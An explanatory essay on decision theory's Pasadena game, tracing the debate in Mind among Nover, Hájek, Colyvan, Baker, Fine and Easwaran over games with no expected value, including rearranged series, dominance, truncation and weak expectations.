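# "Complex Expectations": Hájek and Nover on games that have no expected value

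## The Pasadena game and why it has no expected value

*Complex Expectations* (2008), by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, is the third in a series of papers in the philosophy journal *Mind* about the Pasadena game, a coin-tossing game that has no expected value. The papers discuss how decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, should treat the game. *Complex Expectations* replies to Terrence Fine, who showed that the theory's standard axioms permit any finite value for the game. Hájek and Nover conclude that the theory needs new axioms.

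### Utility, expectation and dominance

Decision theorists measure how good an outcome is by a number, its utility. Goodsell (2023) illustrates the scale in *Unbounded Utility*: an outcome of utility 6 counts for twice as much as an outcome of utility 3, because a quarter chance of the first is worth as much as a half chance of the second. Utility is not usually proportional to money, since a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man, as Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738. But the games in this debate are defined so that each dollar adds one unit of utility, however many dollars the player already has.

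A game, or gamble, is an option that yields each of its possible payoffs with a known probability. To find its expectation, or expected value, one multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. A fair coin toss that pays $6 on heads and costs $2 on tails has an expectation of $3 − $1 = $2, and standard theory treats the toss as worth exactly that.

When a game has infinitely many possible payoffs, the sum that gives its expectation can depend on the order of the terms. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, test for this by adding up the positive and negative terms separately. If at least one of the two totals is finite, the whole sum is the same in every order, and the game has an expectation, although it may be infinite. For example, if the terms are 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on, the positive terms total 4/3 and the negative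 terms total −2/3, so the sum is 2/3 in any order. If both totals are infinite, the order makes a difference, so the sum has no well-defined value and the game has no expectation.

Some sums that fail the test still converge to a finite number if one adds the terms in the order given. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent. Reordering its terms can make it add up to any number.

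Dominance is a separate principle that ranks games without adding up their payoffs. One game is better than another if it pays more however the coin lands. Vallentyne and Lauwers state a slightly broader version, in which the better game never pays less and sometimes pays more. Both versions compare payoffs for each way the coin could land, so they apply only when the same tosses determine both payoffs.

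### The game

*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) introduced the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, on toss n. The player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and pays that amount if n is even. The probability that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each payoff multiplied by its probability is 1/n when n is odd and −1/n when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff in dollars | Weighted payoff | Running total |
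|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 (about 2.67) | +1/3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 (6.40) | +1/5 | 0.78 |

The running total alternates above and below the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2, about 0.69) and converges to it. By this calculation, the game is worth about 69 cents.

The game still fails the test for an expectation because its gains and losses each add up to infinity. The losses contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, which is half of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and that series grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The gains contribute 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, and each of these terms is larger than the corresponding loss.

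### Reordering the terms

A different order therefore gives a different answer. Vallentyne and Lauwers take two gains for every loss:

(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + …

The reordered series contains every gain and every loss of the original game exactly once, yet its total is 1.5 ln 2, about 1.04. The original series totals ln 2, so halving every term gives a series, 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., that totals half of ln 2. When the halved terms are added in order to the even-numbered terms of the original, the second term cancels, the fourth becomes −1/2, the sixth cancels, the eighth becomes −1/4, and so on, while the odd-numbered terms stay the same. The result is the reordered series, so its total must be ln 2 plus half of ln 2.

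Taking one gain for every two losses lowers the total instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the order 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which sums to half of ln 2, about 0.35.

By a theorem of Bernhard Riemann's, the terms can be reordered to sum to any number. To reach 3, we add gains until the total passes 3, which takes 57 of them, and then subtract the first loss, 1/2. We add gains again until the total is back above 3, which takes about a hundred more, then subtract the next loss, and so on. The gains sum to infinity, so they can always bring the total back above 3. The steps shrink towards zero, so the total converges to 3. Similar methods make the total go to plus or minus infinity.

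Nover and Hájek reject the obvious response, which is to add the terms in the order of the tosses. They imagine a pack of cards, each stating what the player receives for one possible outcome. Someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The player is still promised the same payoffs for the same outcomes, so the game is the same and its value cannot have changed. But anyone who adds the terms in the new order may reach a different total. On this view, the order of adding is part of how the game is described, which should not affect what the game is worth.

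The story is persuasive about cards but perhaps less so about coins, because shuffling the cards leaves the tosses in their old sequence. A defender of the natural order can say that this sequence was the relevant one all along. A device that the Stanford Encyclopedia uses to answer a different worry, that the tossing might take too long, helps Nover and Hájek here. A dart that lands at random on a line replaces the coin. Half of the line stands for heads on the first toss, a quarter for heads on the second, and so on, so a single throw settles the outcome. The probabilities and payoffs are those of the Pasadena game, but no outcome comes before any other in time, and the segments could lie along the line in any order. If the dart game and the coin game are worth the same, the sequence of tosses cannot fix their value.

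Nover and Hájek also reject two restrictions that would keep such games out of the theory, one allowing only games with finitely many possible outcomes and the other capping utility. Both would work mathematically, since a finite list of terms has the same sum in every order and capped payoffs could not grow fast enough to make the expectation undefined, but a restriction also needs a good reason. Richard Jeffrey gave a practical one, that anyone who offers a game with unlimited prizes is lying, because no bank is that large. Goodsell replies that nobody needs to guarantee the prizes. The chance of being paid can fall as the debt grows, and so long as it falls slowly enough, the expectation remains undefined. Even a one per cent chance of playing the Pasadena game has no expectation, because dividing every term by a hundred leaves the totals of the positive and negative terms infinite. A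 person who gives the offer that much credence therefore faces an option with no expectation.

Goodsell repeats Vann McGee's argument against a ceiling on utility. Suppose that the value of happy lives has an upper limit and that a world with some large number of them is already close to it. Someone must choose between two benefits, each with a probability of one half. The first is an extra chocolate bar for the only person in an otherwise empty world. The second is saving 99 times as many people as are already safe in the crowded world. The extra lives add almost nothing so close to the limit, so the chocolate bar is the better choice. Goodsell finds that verdict ridiculous. Defenders of a ceiling, including Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, have to accept it or explain it away.

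### Three companion games

The debate uses three other games, all played with the same coin.

| Game | Payoff if the first heads is on toss n | Weighted payoffs | Sum in toss order | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 2ⁿ/n, won if n is odd, paid if n is even | 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, … | ln 2, about 0.69 | undefined |
| Altadena | the Pasadena payoff plus 1 | 3/2, −1/4, 11/24, −3/16, … | 1 + ln 2, about 1.69 | undefined |
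| St Petersburg | 2ⁿ | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | infinite | infinite |
| Alternating St Petersburg | (−2)ⁿ | −1, 1, −1, 1, … | none: it swings between −1 and 0 | undefined |

The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game whatever happens, so it is plainly the better game. But a theory that compares games only by their expectations cannot rank the two, because neither has an expectation. This objection is still current, and Wilkinson's *Flummoxing expectations* (2024) opens with the same pair of games.

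The St Petersburg game is by far the oldest of the four. Nicolaus Bernoulli devised the first version in 1713, and its puzzle is that the expectation seems too high, since a player who will probably win $2 or $4 should apparently pay any finite price to take part. But the expectation does exist, because there are no losses and the sum is therefore infinite in every order. Hájek and Nover have even defended the infinite valuation by comparing the game with shortened versions. A version that is called off if heads has not come up by the tenth toss is worth $10, and one with a limit of eleven tosses is worth $11. The full game never pays less than any of these and sometimes pays more, so by dominance it is worth more than any of them.

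That reasoning does not apply to the Pasadena game. The values of its shortened versions go up and down like the running total (1, then 0.50, then 0.83), and the full game does not dominate any of them because the later tosses bring losses as well as gains.

### Ill-posed, silent or contradictory

Mark Colyvan's *No expectations* (2006) was the first reply in *Mind*. He argued that the paradox exposes a limit of standard decision theory, and that whether to play the Pasadena game at all is an ill-posed question. He proposed to get past this limit mostly with dominance reasoning, which readily ranks Altadena above Pasadena. Dominance does little to help someone decide whether Pasadena is worth a dollar, since the game pays more than any fixed price in some outcomes and less in others, so neither option dominates. Colyvan presumably wouldn't consider this a defect, because he thinks the question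 has no answer. Dominance is also fragile. If Altadena paid a dollar less than Pasadena only when heads first appeared on the hundredth toss, dominance could no longer rank the two games, though hardly anyone would change their mind about which to play.

In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) argued that the question is well posed. Colyvan's own description of the game seems to support them, because every outcome has a definite probability and a definite utility, which is all that a decision problem normally needs. They conceded that the existing preference axioms, the rules of consistent choice on which expected utility rests, leave the value of the game indeterminate. They suggested adding axioms until it became determinate, an idea that the 2008 paper develops. They also welcomed Colyvan's pluralism about decision rules and wanted to take it further, aiming eventually to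 unify the rules.

In *Putting Expectations In Order* (2007), Alan Baker thought that both sides had misdescribed the trouble, because standard theory gives too many verdicts on the Pasadena game, and they conflict. His description is right if an expectation is whatever one gets by adding up the payoff table as written, since the theory then gives 0.69 for one table and 1.04 for another. But if an expectation must by definition be the same in every order of addition, the game has none and the theory gives no verdict.

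His second claim matters more. He argued that standard theory is sensitive to order, and should be. If that is correct, the dropped cards do not show what Nover and Hájek wanted them to show, and the game could have a single correct value. (Kenny Easwaran later defended ln 2 as that value for a different reason, based on the average payoff over repeated plays.) Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011) offer some support in *Value without absolute convergence*. They argue that the good and bad days of a life should be added in an order that respects time, because nobody can live through Monday and Wednesday without living through Tuesday. They extend the idea to gambles by appealing to the structure of the probabilities and payoffs. That is a substantial step, though, because a person lives through all of the days, whereas a player of the Pasadena game receives exactly one of the payoffs.

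Baker's third contribution was the alternating St Petersburg game, which he considered the genuine paradox. Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives Pasadena a value of 0.69 and Altadena 1.69, but it gives the alternating game no value, since the running total goes −1, 0, −1, 0 and never settles. No other order would produce a finite value either, because every term is 1 or −1 and the steps never shrink.

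## Why Hájek and Nover think the standard axioms are too weak

Colyvan and Baker both asked what to make of the sum of weighted payoffs, but Terrence Fine began with preferences. In *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles*, Fine (2008) asked which values a person can give these games without violating the standard axioms of decision theory, and found that the axioms allow any finite values. Someone can value Pasadena at $100, Altadena at −$5 and St Petersburg at $3, and still choose consistently among all the games that have finite expectations.

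### The standard axioms

The usual axioms go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work. Ordering requires that a person can compare any two gambles, and that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Independence concerns gambles whose prizes are other gambles. As Goodsell (2025) states it in *Symmetries of Value*, X is at least as good as Y exactly when some chance of X, with a third gamble Z otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. If X, Y and Z are sure payoffs of $10, $4 and $0, that mixture is a 40 per cent chance of $10 and a 60 per cent chance of nothing.

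Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a linear utility function represents them. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) presents this theorem as the justification for maximising expected utility. A utility function is linear if the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. If X is worth 10 and Y is worth 20, a 30 per cent chance of X and a 70 per cent chance of Y are together worth 17.

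A game with finitely many payoffs is a mixture of sure payoffs, so linearity makes its value equal its expectation. The Pasadena game has infinitely many payoffs, so splitting them off one at a time always leaves a remaining game. Before the first toss, it is a half chance of $2 and a half chance of the game that remains after one tail, so its value is 1 plus half the value of that remaining game. Splitting off the second toss as well gives 1 − 1/2 plus a quarter of the value of the game that remains after two tails. Splitting off n tosses gives the running total plus 1/2ⁿ times the value of the game that remains after n tails.

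Adding in toss order gives ln 2 only if the last term shrinks to zero, and none of the axioms requires it to. A person who values the Pasadena game at $100 must value the game that remains after ten tails at about $101,739, whereas adding in toss order would value it at about $49. The higher figure is peculiar, but it doesn't contradict the remaining game's expected value, because that game has none either.

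### Why the three values are free

Fine worked with linear utility. What follows is a reconstruction of how such a proof can go, and his own steps may differ.

The aim is a valuation that is linear in probabilities and equals the expectation wherever the expectation is finite. Any such valuation satisfies the axioms. It orders all gambles because it gives each a real number. Linearity guarantees independence. It also guarantees continuity, because the value of a mixture of X and Z passes through every number between their values as the chance of X rises from zero to one.

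Choosing the three games' values arbitrarily could lead to a contradiction only if two different mixtures of games could produce the same probability distribution. Suppose a coin toss between Pasadena and some game X offered the same payoffs, with the same probabilities, as a coin toss between Altadena and some game Y, where X and Y have finite expectations. Linearity would then require Altadena's value minus Pasadena's to equal the expectation of X minus the expectation of Y.

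But this never happens, because the games have almost no payoffs in common:

| Game | First five payoffs in dollars |
|---|---|
| Pasadena | 2, −2, 8/3, −4, 32/5 |
| Altadena | 3, −1, 11/3, −3, 37/5 |
| St Petersburg | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |

The only payoff that appears in more than one of the full lists is $2, which both Pasadena and St Petersburg pay on the first toss. Altadena has none of Pasadena's payoffs, so to match a coin toss that includes Pasadena, Y would have to include Pasadena's payoffs with the same probabilities. Y's gains and losses would then each add up to infinity, and Y would have no expectation after all.

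The same reasoning covers mixtures of all three games. A weighted sum of their probability distributions has a finite expectation only if all three weights are zero, so we can choose each game's value freely. With the values above, a gamble that offers equal chances of Pasadena, Altadena, St Petersburg and a sure $10 is worth (100 − 5 + 3 + 10)/4 = $27. A standard theorem of linear algebra extends the valuation to every other gamble.

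### Adding payoffs instead of probabilities

The construction leaves out the most obvious fact about the two games, that Altadena pays a dollar more than Pasadena however the coin lands. It uses only probability distributions, which list each game's payoffs and their chances but don't record which payoffs in the two games come from the same tosses.

A valuation could also be linear in payoffs, which would make the value of two games played on the same tosses the sum of their separate values. Altadena is Pasadena plus a sure dollar, so it would have to be worth exactly one dollar more. Linearity would still leave Pasadena's own value open. It would leave St Petersburg's open too, because the differences between its payoffs and Pasadena's, weighted by their probabilities, are 0, 3/2, 2/3, 5/4 and so on, which add up to infinity.

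Adding payoffs in this way conflicts with valuing games by their probability distributions. Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* discusses a proof of this by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. Three versions of the St Petersburg game are enough to show the conflict. The first is the ordinary game. The second, a reversed version, swaps heads and tails on the first toss only. The third, a delayed version, ignores the first toss and starts counting at the second. All three have the same probability distribution, so they should have the same value, v.

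If the first toss is heads, the ordinary version pays $2 and the reversed version pays twice what the delayed version pays. If the first toss is tails, the ordinary and reversed versions swap payoffs. Either way, together they pay $2 plus twice the delayed version's payoff. If all three versions have the same value v, adding payoffs gives 2v = 2 + 2v, which no finite v satisfies. Anyone who wants to add payoffs toss by toss must therefore either deny that the St Petersburg game has a finite value or let two games with identical odds differ in value.

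### The argument of *Complex Expectations*

One could take Fine's result as good news. If no valuation of the Pasadena game leads to inconsistency, perhaps there was never a paradox. Hájek and Nover rejected that reading in *Complex Expectations*. (The title does not announce complex-valued payoffs, since every payoff in these games is a real number.) Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. The standard axioms allow a person to value Pasadena above both Altadena and St Petersburg.
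2. Dominance reasoning and intuition both condemn that ranking.
3. An adequate theory of rational choice would not allow it.
4. So the standard theory is inadequate and needs new axioms.

Hájek and Nover call this a reductio of the standard theory. It is slightly unusual because the axioms allow the absurd ranking but don't imply it. Someone who ranks Altadena above Pasadena also satisfies them. The argument refutes the idea that satisfying the axioms is all that rationality requires.

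The ranking violates dominance on both counts, though the case is weaker for St Petersburg. Altadena pays more than Pasadena however the coin lands. St Petersburg pays the same as Pasadena if the first toss is heads and more if heads first comes up later, so this comparison needs the broader version of dominance, which allows ties. Dominance does not rank St Petersburg against Altadena, because Altadena pays $3 if the first toss is heads and St Petersburg pays only $2.

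The earlier comparison with shortened games rules out every finite value v for St Petersburg. A version with a limit of more than v tosses is worth more than v, and the full game dominates it. St Petersburg is therefore better than anything with a finite value, including Altadena if Altadena has one.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, extend this reasoning. Suppose some prize, such as true love, is worth more than every finite sum of money. The St Petersburg game always pays a finite sum, so keeping the prize dominates swapping it for a ticket. The ticket is therefore worth more than any finite sum but less than anything that exceeds them all. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no sure outcome could be a fair price for the ticket, and that introducing exotic infinite numbers does not solve the problem.

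If St Petersburg is better than every sum of money, continuity is false. Continuity requires some chance of St Petersburg, with nothing otherwise, to be exactly as good as a sure dollar, but every positive chance is better than the dollar. A one-in-a-thousand chance, for example, is better than the same chance of playing a version limited to 2,000 tosses, and that is already worth $2. For smaller chances, the same argument works with a higher limit. Goodsell therefore keeps continuity for sure outcomes but replaces it with stochastic dominance for gambles in general. The standard axioms are too weak to exclude the bad rankings and also inconsistent with the principle that would exclude them, so Hájek and Nover need to revise the theory, as they asked, and not just add axioms.

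### Doubts about the premises

The claim about what the axioms allow is mathematically secure. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, starts from the same result before proposing to value games by their average payoff over many plays. Which axioms are standard is more debatable. According to *Unbounded Utility*, von Neumann and Morgenstern did not admit single gambles with unlimited payoffs. Savage had a further axiom, which places the value of a gamble between the values of its possible outcomes and conflicts with unbounded utility. A traditionalist could therefore say that Fine applied the axioms to games they were not designed for. But this defence would replace a bad verdict on these games with no verdict, and Hájek and Nover's original complaint was that the theory cannot rank Altadena above Pasadena.

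Fine wrote of "the dominance claimed for the Altadena game", which suggests that he did not regard it as settled. His framework gives a reason for caution, because the axioms compare probability distributions, while dominance compares payoffs toss by toss. Someone who accepts only the axioms therefore cannot use the comparison on which Hájek and Nover rely. This reply is weak, however, because stochastic dominance gives the same ranking and needs only the distributions. Whatever the threshold, Altadena is at least as likely as Pasadena to have a payoff above it. For example, the chance of winning more than $2.50 is 1/6 in Pasadena and 2/3 in Altadena, and the chance of losing more than $1.50 is 1/3 in Pasadena and 1/12 in Altadena.

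Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rationality does not always require choosing the dominant option in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs separate two arguments for this. In one, a person has infinitely many options, each worse than some other, so they can't be blamed for choosing a dominated one. In the other, a person makes a series of choices, and their earlier self cannot control their later one. Neither argument applies to someone who chooses once between the Pasadena and Altadena games.

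A more serious worry is that respecting dominance causes its own problems when payoffs are unlimited. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values finite gambles at their expectations and always respects dominance. She holds a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 plus another such ticket, played with a different coin, in exchange for hers. Travelling to make the swap costs $50, which is less than the $100 she would gain, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes that ticket worth $16. The swap would now bring her $116, but her own ticket is worth more than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She has paid $50 to end up with the ticket she started with, and she would have done the same whatever the stranger's coin had shown.

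Russell and Isaacs blame Lin's preferences, which they think violate the natural principle that if B would be at least as good as A whatever one learned, then B is at least as good as A now. Goodsell prefers to give up that principle and keep unlimited payoffs. Neither side proposes to rank Pasadena above Altadena, so their disagreement doesn't undermine the second premise of the 2008 argument. But it does show that an axiom can be as natural as dominance and still have to be given up.

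In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen call the ranking that Fine's result permits "arguably weird", but respond by limiting utility. On their approach, the games have ordinary expectations and the existing axioms are strong enough. The 2008 argument therefore also depends on the assumption, defended in the earlier papers, that games with unlimited utility belong in the theory.

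### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Nicholas Smith (2014) questions whether a rational person must take every outcome into account. He asks whether the values and probabilities of a gamble's possible outcomes must determine how much an ideally rational person values the gamble, a principle he calls evaluative compositionality. Fine's result casts doubt on whether the axioms require this. Two people can agree about the value of every dollar and the probability of every toss, yet one can value the Pasadena game at $100 and the other at −$5 without either violating the axioms.

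Smith argues that rationality does not require anyone to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. His method, truncation, leaves such outcomes out. It violates compositionality too, but he considers the violation limited, whereas a simpler response to the Pasadena game would violate the principle on a large scale.

A simple version of the idea ranks these games as Hájek and Nover wanted, without a new axiom about infinite games. Suppose someone ignores every outcome less likely than one in a thousand, so only the first nine tosses count. Pasadena is then worth about 75 cents, Altadena about $1.74 and St Petersburg $9. With a threshold of one in a million, nineteen tosses count and the values are about 72 cents, $1.72 and $19.

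But the same rule violates dominance in other cases. A game that pays the same as Pasadena if it ends within nine tosses, and a dollar more if it runs longer, is better by dominance. Yet a person who ignores everything beyond the ninth toss must rate the two games equal. Smith could use dominance to break such ties, but he would then be adding a principle of the kind Hájek and Nover asked for.

Sprenger and Heesen object that the choice of which small probabilities to neglect is arbitrary and can produce any verdict. They aimed this objection at Easwaran, but it also bears on truncation. In the Pasadena game, the losses after the ninth toss have a combined probability of about 1 in 770, and ignoring only those losses leaves a game of infinite value. Ignoring only the gains after the ninth toss, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 1,500, makes the game infinitely bad. Sprenger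 and Heesen argue that insisting on ignoring gains and losses evenly assumes that one way of neglecting outcomes is privileged, which is the point in dispute.

A threshold that depends only on probability is less arbitrary than this suggests, since it was not designed to favour gains or losses. But which outcomes it excludes depends on how finely one describes them. If ten further tosses follow the game and affect nothing, each outcome splits into 1,024 less likely ones. Even a head on the first toss then becomes 1,024 outcomes with a probability of 1/2,048 each, and a person who ignores outcomes less likely than one in a thousand would ignore the entire game. Grouping outcomes by payoff solves this problem, but it returns if each sequence of extra tosses changes the payoff by a different fraction of a cent.

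In a 2014 reply to Smith, Hájek called Smith's solution revisionist. He also had a reason to think that the full game has a definite value. As Goodsell reports, Hájek identified six proposals, including Easwaran's, that all value Pasadena at ln 2, and he called their agreement "hexangulation". If the six are largely independent, it would be a strange coincidence for them to agree on a number that had nothing to do with the game. Their agreement counts for less if they share an assumption, such as that very large gains and very large losses should be treated evenly.

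## Valuing a game by its weak expectation

Kenny Easwaran accepted Fine's result but looked for a further constraint in the Pasadena game's payoffs over many plays. In *Strong and weak expectations*, he showed that the average payoff converges to ln 2, but only in a weaker sense than the usual one. He called ln 2 the game's weak expectation and tentatively proposed it as the value of a single play.

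### Two laws of large numbers

If someone keeps playing a game with a finite expectation, the strong law of large numbers implies that their average payoff converges to that expectation with probability one. The weak law implies that for any margin, such as one cent, the probability that the average after n plays is within that margin of the expectation tends to one as n grows.

The two laws differ in how long the average stays close. Under the strong law, with probability one, the average eventually enters the one-cent margin and stays there. The weak law allows the average to leave the margin infinitely often, as long as the probability that it is outside after n plays approaches zero as n grows.

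Easwaran turned both laws into definitions, which Vallentyne and Lauwers set out side by side. A game's strong expectation is the number to which the average payoff converges with probability one, and its weak expectation is the number to which the average converges in probability. A finite strong expectation equals the ordinary expectation, so the Pasadena game, which has no ordinary expectation, has no finite strong expectation either. Every game with a finite ordinary expectation has an equal weak expectation. Valuing games by their weak expectations therefore keeps all the finite values that standard theory gives and adds new ones.

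The argument for valuing a game by its weak expectation starts from repeated plays. Someone who plays the Pasadena game often enough will very probably end up behind if they pay 80 cents per play and ahead if they pay 60 cents. Easwaran concludes that the weak expectation should guide a single play too. Altadena's weak expectation is 1 + ln 2, exactly a dollar more than Pasadena's, so the proposal would also rule out the ranking on which Hájek and Nover based their reductio.

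Hájek and Nover discuss the proposal in *Complex Expectations*. On Sprenger and Heesen's reading, neither Easwaran nor Hájek and Nover reach a final verdict on it. Vallentyne and Lauwers find the proposal compelling and build their own theory on it.

### Which games have a weak expectation

A game has a finite weak expectation if and only if it meets two conditions, which Vallentyne and Lauwers take from William Feller's probability textbook.

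- The tail condition: multiply any amount x by the probability that the game pays or costs more than x. The product must tend to zero as x grows.
- The cut-off condition: replace every payoff larger than x, whether a gain or a loss, with zero, and work out the expectation of what remains. As x grows, these expectations must converge to a finite number. That number is the weak expectation.

The tail condition limits the influence of single plays. In a run of n plays, one payoff of n dollars moves the average by a dollar, and the expected number of payoffs larger than that is n times their probability. If this product does not shrink as n grows, a single huge payoff is as likely to shift the average of a long run as that of a short one. Berkes, Karatzas and Schachermayer (2026), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Lacunary/Hereditary Laws of Large Numbers*, restate the underlying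 theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Feller. When the tail condition holds, the average of n plays is very likely to be close to the expectation of the game cut off at n. The cut-off condition also requires these expectations to approach a limit as n grows.

In the Pasadena game, if the first heads comes on toss n, the size of the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, and from the second toss onwards the probability of a larger size is 1/2ⁿ. Multiplying the size by this probability gives 1/n, which tends to zero. For amounts between two payoff sizes, the product can be almost twice as large, but it still tends to zero. The cut-off expectations are running totals of the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, so they converge to ln 2.

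| Game | Amount x times the chance of a larger payoff | Expectation when cut off at x | Finite weak expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | tends to 0 | converges to ln 2 | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| Altadena | tends to 0 | converges to 1 + ln 2 | 1 + ln 2, about 1.69 |
| St Petersburg | stays between 1 and 2 | grows without limit | none |
| Alternating St Petersburg | stays between 1 and 2 | swings between −1 and 0 | none |

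Raising the cut-off includes smaller payoffs before larger ones, so the weak expectation adds the terms in order of payoff size. Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that this goes against Nover and Hájek's view that no order is privileged. In the Pasadena game, the order of size happens to match the order of the tosses, but the weak expectation depends only on how likely each payoff is. It therefore stays at ln 2 when someone shuffles the cards or replaces the coin with a dart, which makes it a better answer to the dropped cards than insisting on the natural order.

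But the value is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a version of Pasadena in which every gain is one per cent larger. The tail condition still holds, but the gains have an infinite total, so the extra one per cent is infinite too, and the cut-off expectations grow without limit. Vallentyne and Lauwers say that this game has an infinite weak expectation and accept that it is worth more than any finite sum. The growth is so slow that the cut-off expectation is not a full dollar higher than Pasadena's until the cut-off admits outcomes in which the first heads comes after about 10⁸⁶ tosses. Making the losses one per cent larger instead would make the game infinitely bad.

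### Why the average never settles

Suppose someone plays the Pasadena game 2²⁰ (about a million) times. On average, one of these plays will have its first heads on toss 20. That play loses about $52,429, which lowers the average payoff by 1/20 of a dollar. In a run of 2³⁰ plays, the corresponding play has its first heads on toss 30 and moves the average by only 1/30 of a dollar. In the alternating St Petersburg game, by contrast, the corresponding play moves the average by a full dollar however long the run is, so the average never becomes reliable.

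But a play can also last much longer than the length of the run would suggest. The chance that one of the first million plays has its first heads on toss 30 is about one in a thousand. That play would cost nearly $36 million and lower the average after a million plays by about $36. Later plays would slowly dilute the loss, but after a hundred million plays it would still lower the average by about 36 cents.

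Such shocks become rarer but never stop. Between the millionth play and the two-millionth, there is roughly a 3 per cent chance of a payoff large enough to move the average by about a dollar or more. Each time the number of plays doubles, there is another such chance, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of doublings so far. These chances add up to infinity, for the same reason that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Since the plays are independent, infinitely many of the shocks occur with probability one. *Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory* (2018) uses this type of argument, known as the Borel–Cantelli lemma, to prove that a game's average payoff cannot converge with probability one unless the game has a finite expectation.

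As Sprenger and Heesen report, Easwaran proved the stronger result that, with probability one, the average in the Pasadena game eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. The game can still have a weak expectation because large departures from ln 2 become ever rarer as play continues, so the average after a fixed, very large number of plays will probably be near ln 2.

Simulations mostly show the calm periods. Sprenger and Heesen note that the simulated averages typically lie near ln 2 for Pasadena and near 1 + ln 2 for Altadena. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a sample average which looks reasonable "may be trying to estimate an object that does not exist", and this applies to graphs of such simulations. The simulations are good evidence of a weak expectation but no evidence of an ordinary one.

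### From many plays to one

It is less clear why a game's long-run behaviour should determine the price of a single play. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. On this view, nobody should use it to value a single play without further information.

A simple variant, which may differ from Alexander's, illustrates the difficulty. It multiplies every Pasadena payoff by a million but gives the player only a one-in-a-million chance of playing. The weak expectation is still ln 2, yet the player receives nothing 999,999 times out of a million and otherwise wins or loses at least $2 million.

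Easwaran could reply that ordinary lotteries are no different. A one-in-a-million chance of $1 million has an expectation of $1, although the ticket almost always pays nothing, and in this debate each dollar adds the same utility. This is a fair point, but a lottery has finitely many payoffs, so the standard axioms fix its value without appeal to repetition. They do not fix the value of the Pasadena game, and the case for ln 2 rests on the long run.

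The long run also has to be very long. If a player pays 80 cents per play and the average payoff after 2²⁰ plays is exactly ln 2, the player is about $112,000 behind. The chance that at least one play in the run wins more than that is about 15 per cent. After 2⁵⁰ plays, which would take some 36 million years at one play a second, the shortfall is proportionally larger, and the chance that a single win exceeds it is still about 15 per cent. That chance falls to about 1 per cent after 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plays. Easwaran's argument requires only that some number of plays is sufficient, which is true. But a player who pays 80 cents a few thousand times can't rely on the result, and someone who plays once has even less reason to.

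### Rare outcomes and limited utility

Sprenger and Heesen object to the argument even when the run is long enough. A player who overpays will very probably end up behind, but has a small chance of ending up enormously ahead. We can conclude that overpaying is a mistake only if we ignore that chance. Ignoring it raises the same problem as Smith's truncation, even though people ignore small risks when they cross a street or board a plane. The average of many Pasadena plays has no ordinary expectation either, so its value depends on which improbable outcomes we choose to ignore.

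One might answer that Easwaran relies on what happens in every sufficiently long run, not on a run of one particular length. Sprenger and Heesen reply that the same problem arises for each length, since the average of n plays has no expectation for any n.

A better defence is that the rule values a game at the number its average payoff is likely to be near in the long run, rather than deleting outcomes and then computing an expectation. The only such number is ln 2, whichever outcomes we might choose to neglect. This shows that the weak expectation is not arbitrary, but it does not show that a likely average is a fair price. When the payoffs are unlimited, an unlikely outcome can matter more than all the likely ones together, and convergence in probability does not depend on how large the unlikely outcomes are.

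Sprenger and Heesen fill the gap by limiting utility. They consider people who each prefer more money to less, but whose utility has an upper and a lower limit, however much they win or lose. Each person can then work out an ordinary expected utility for the average payoff of n plays, and from it a fair price. Sprenger and Heesen prove that as n grows, everyone's price converges to the weak expectation, even if their attitudes to money differ.

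The limit on utilities keeps rare, extreme averages from having much effect on expected utility. Suppose a person's utilities all lie between −100 and 100, and n is so large that the average payoff falls outside a narrow margin around ln 2 only once in 10,000 runs. However extreme the average is in that case, its utility differs from that of ln 2 dollars by at most 200, so the rare cases change the expected utility by at most 200/10,000, or 0.02. Inside the margin, the utility is close to that of ln 2 dollars. Without a limit, the rare cases could change the expected utility by any amount.

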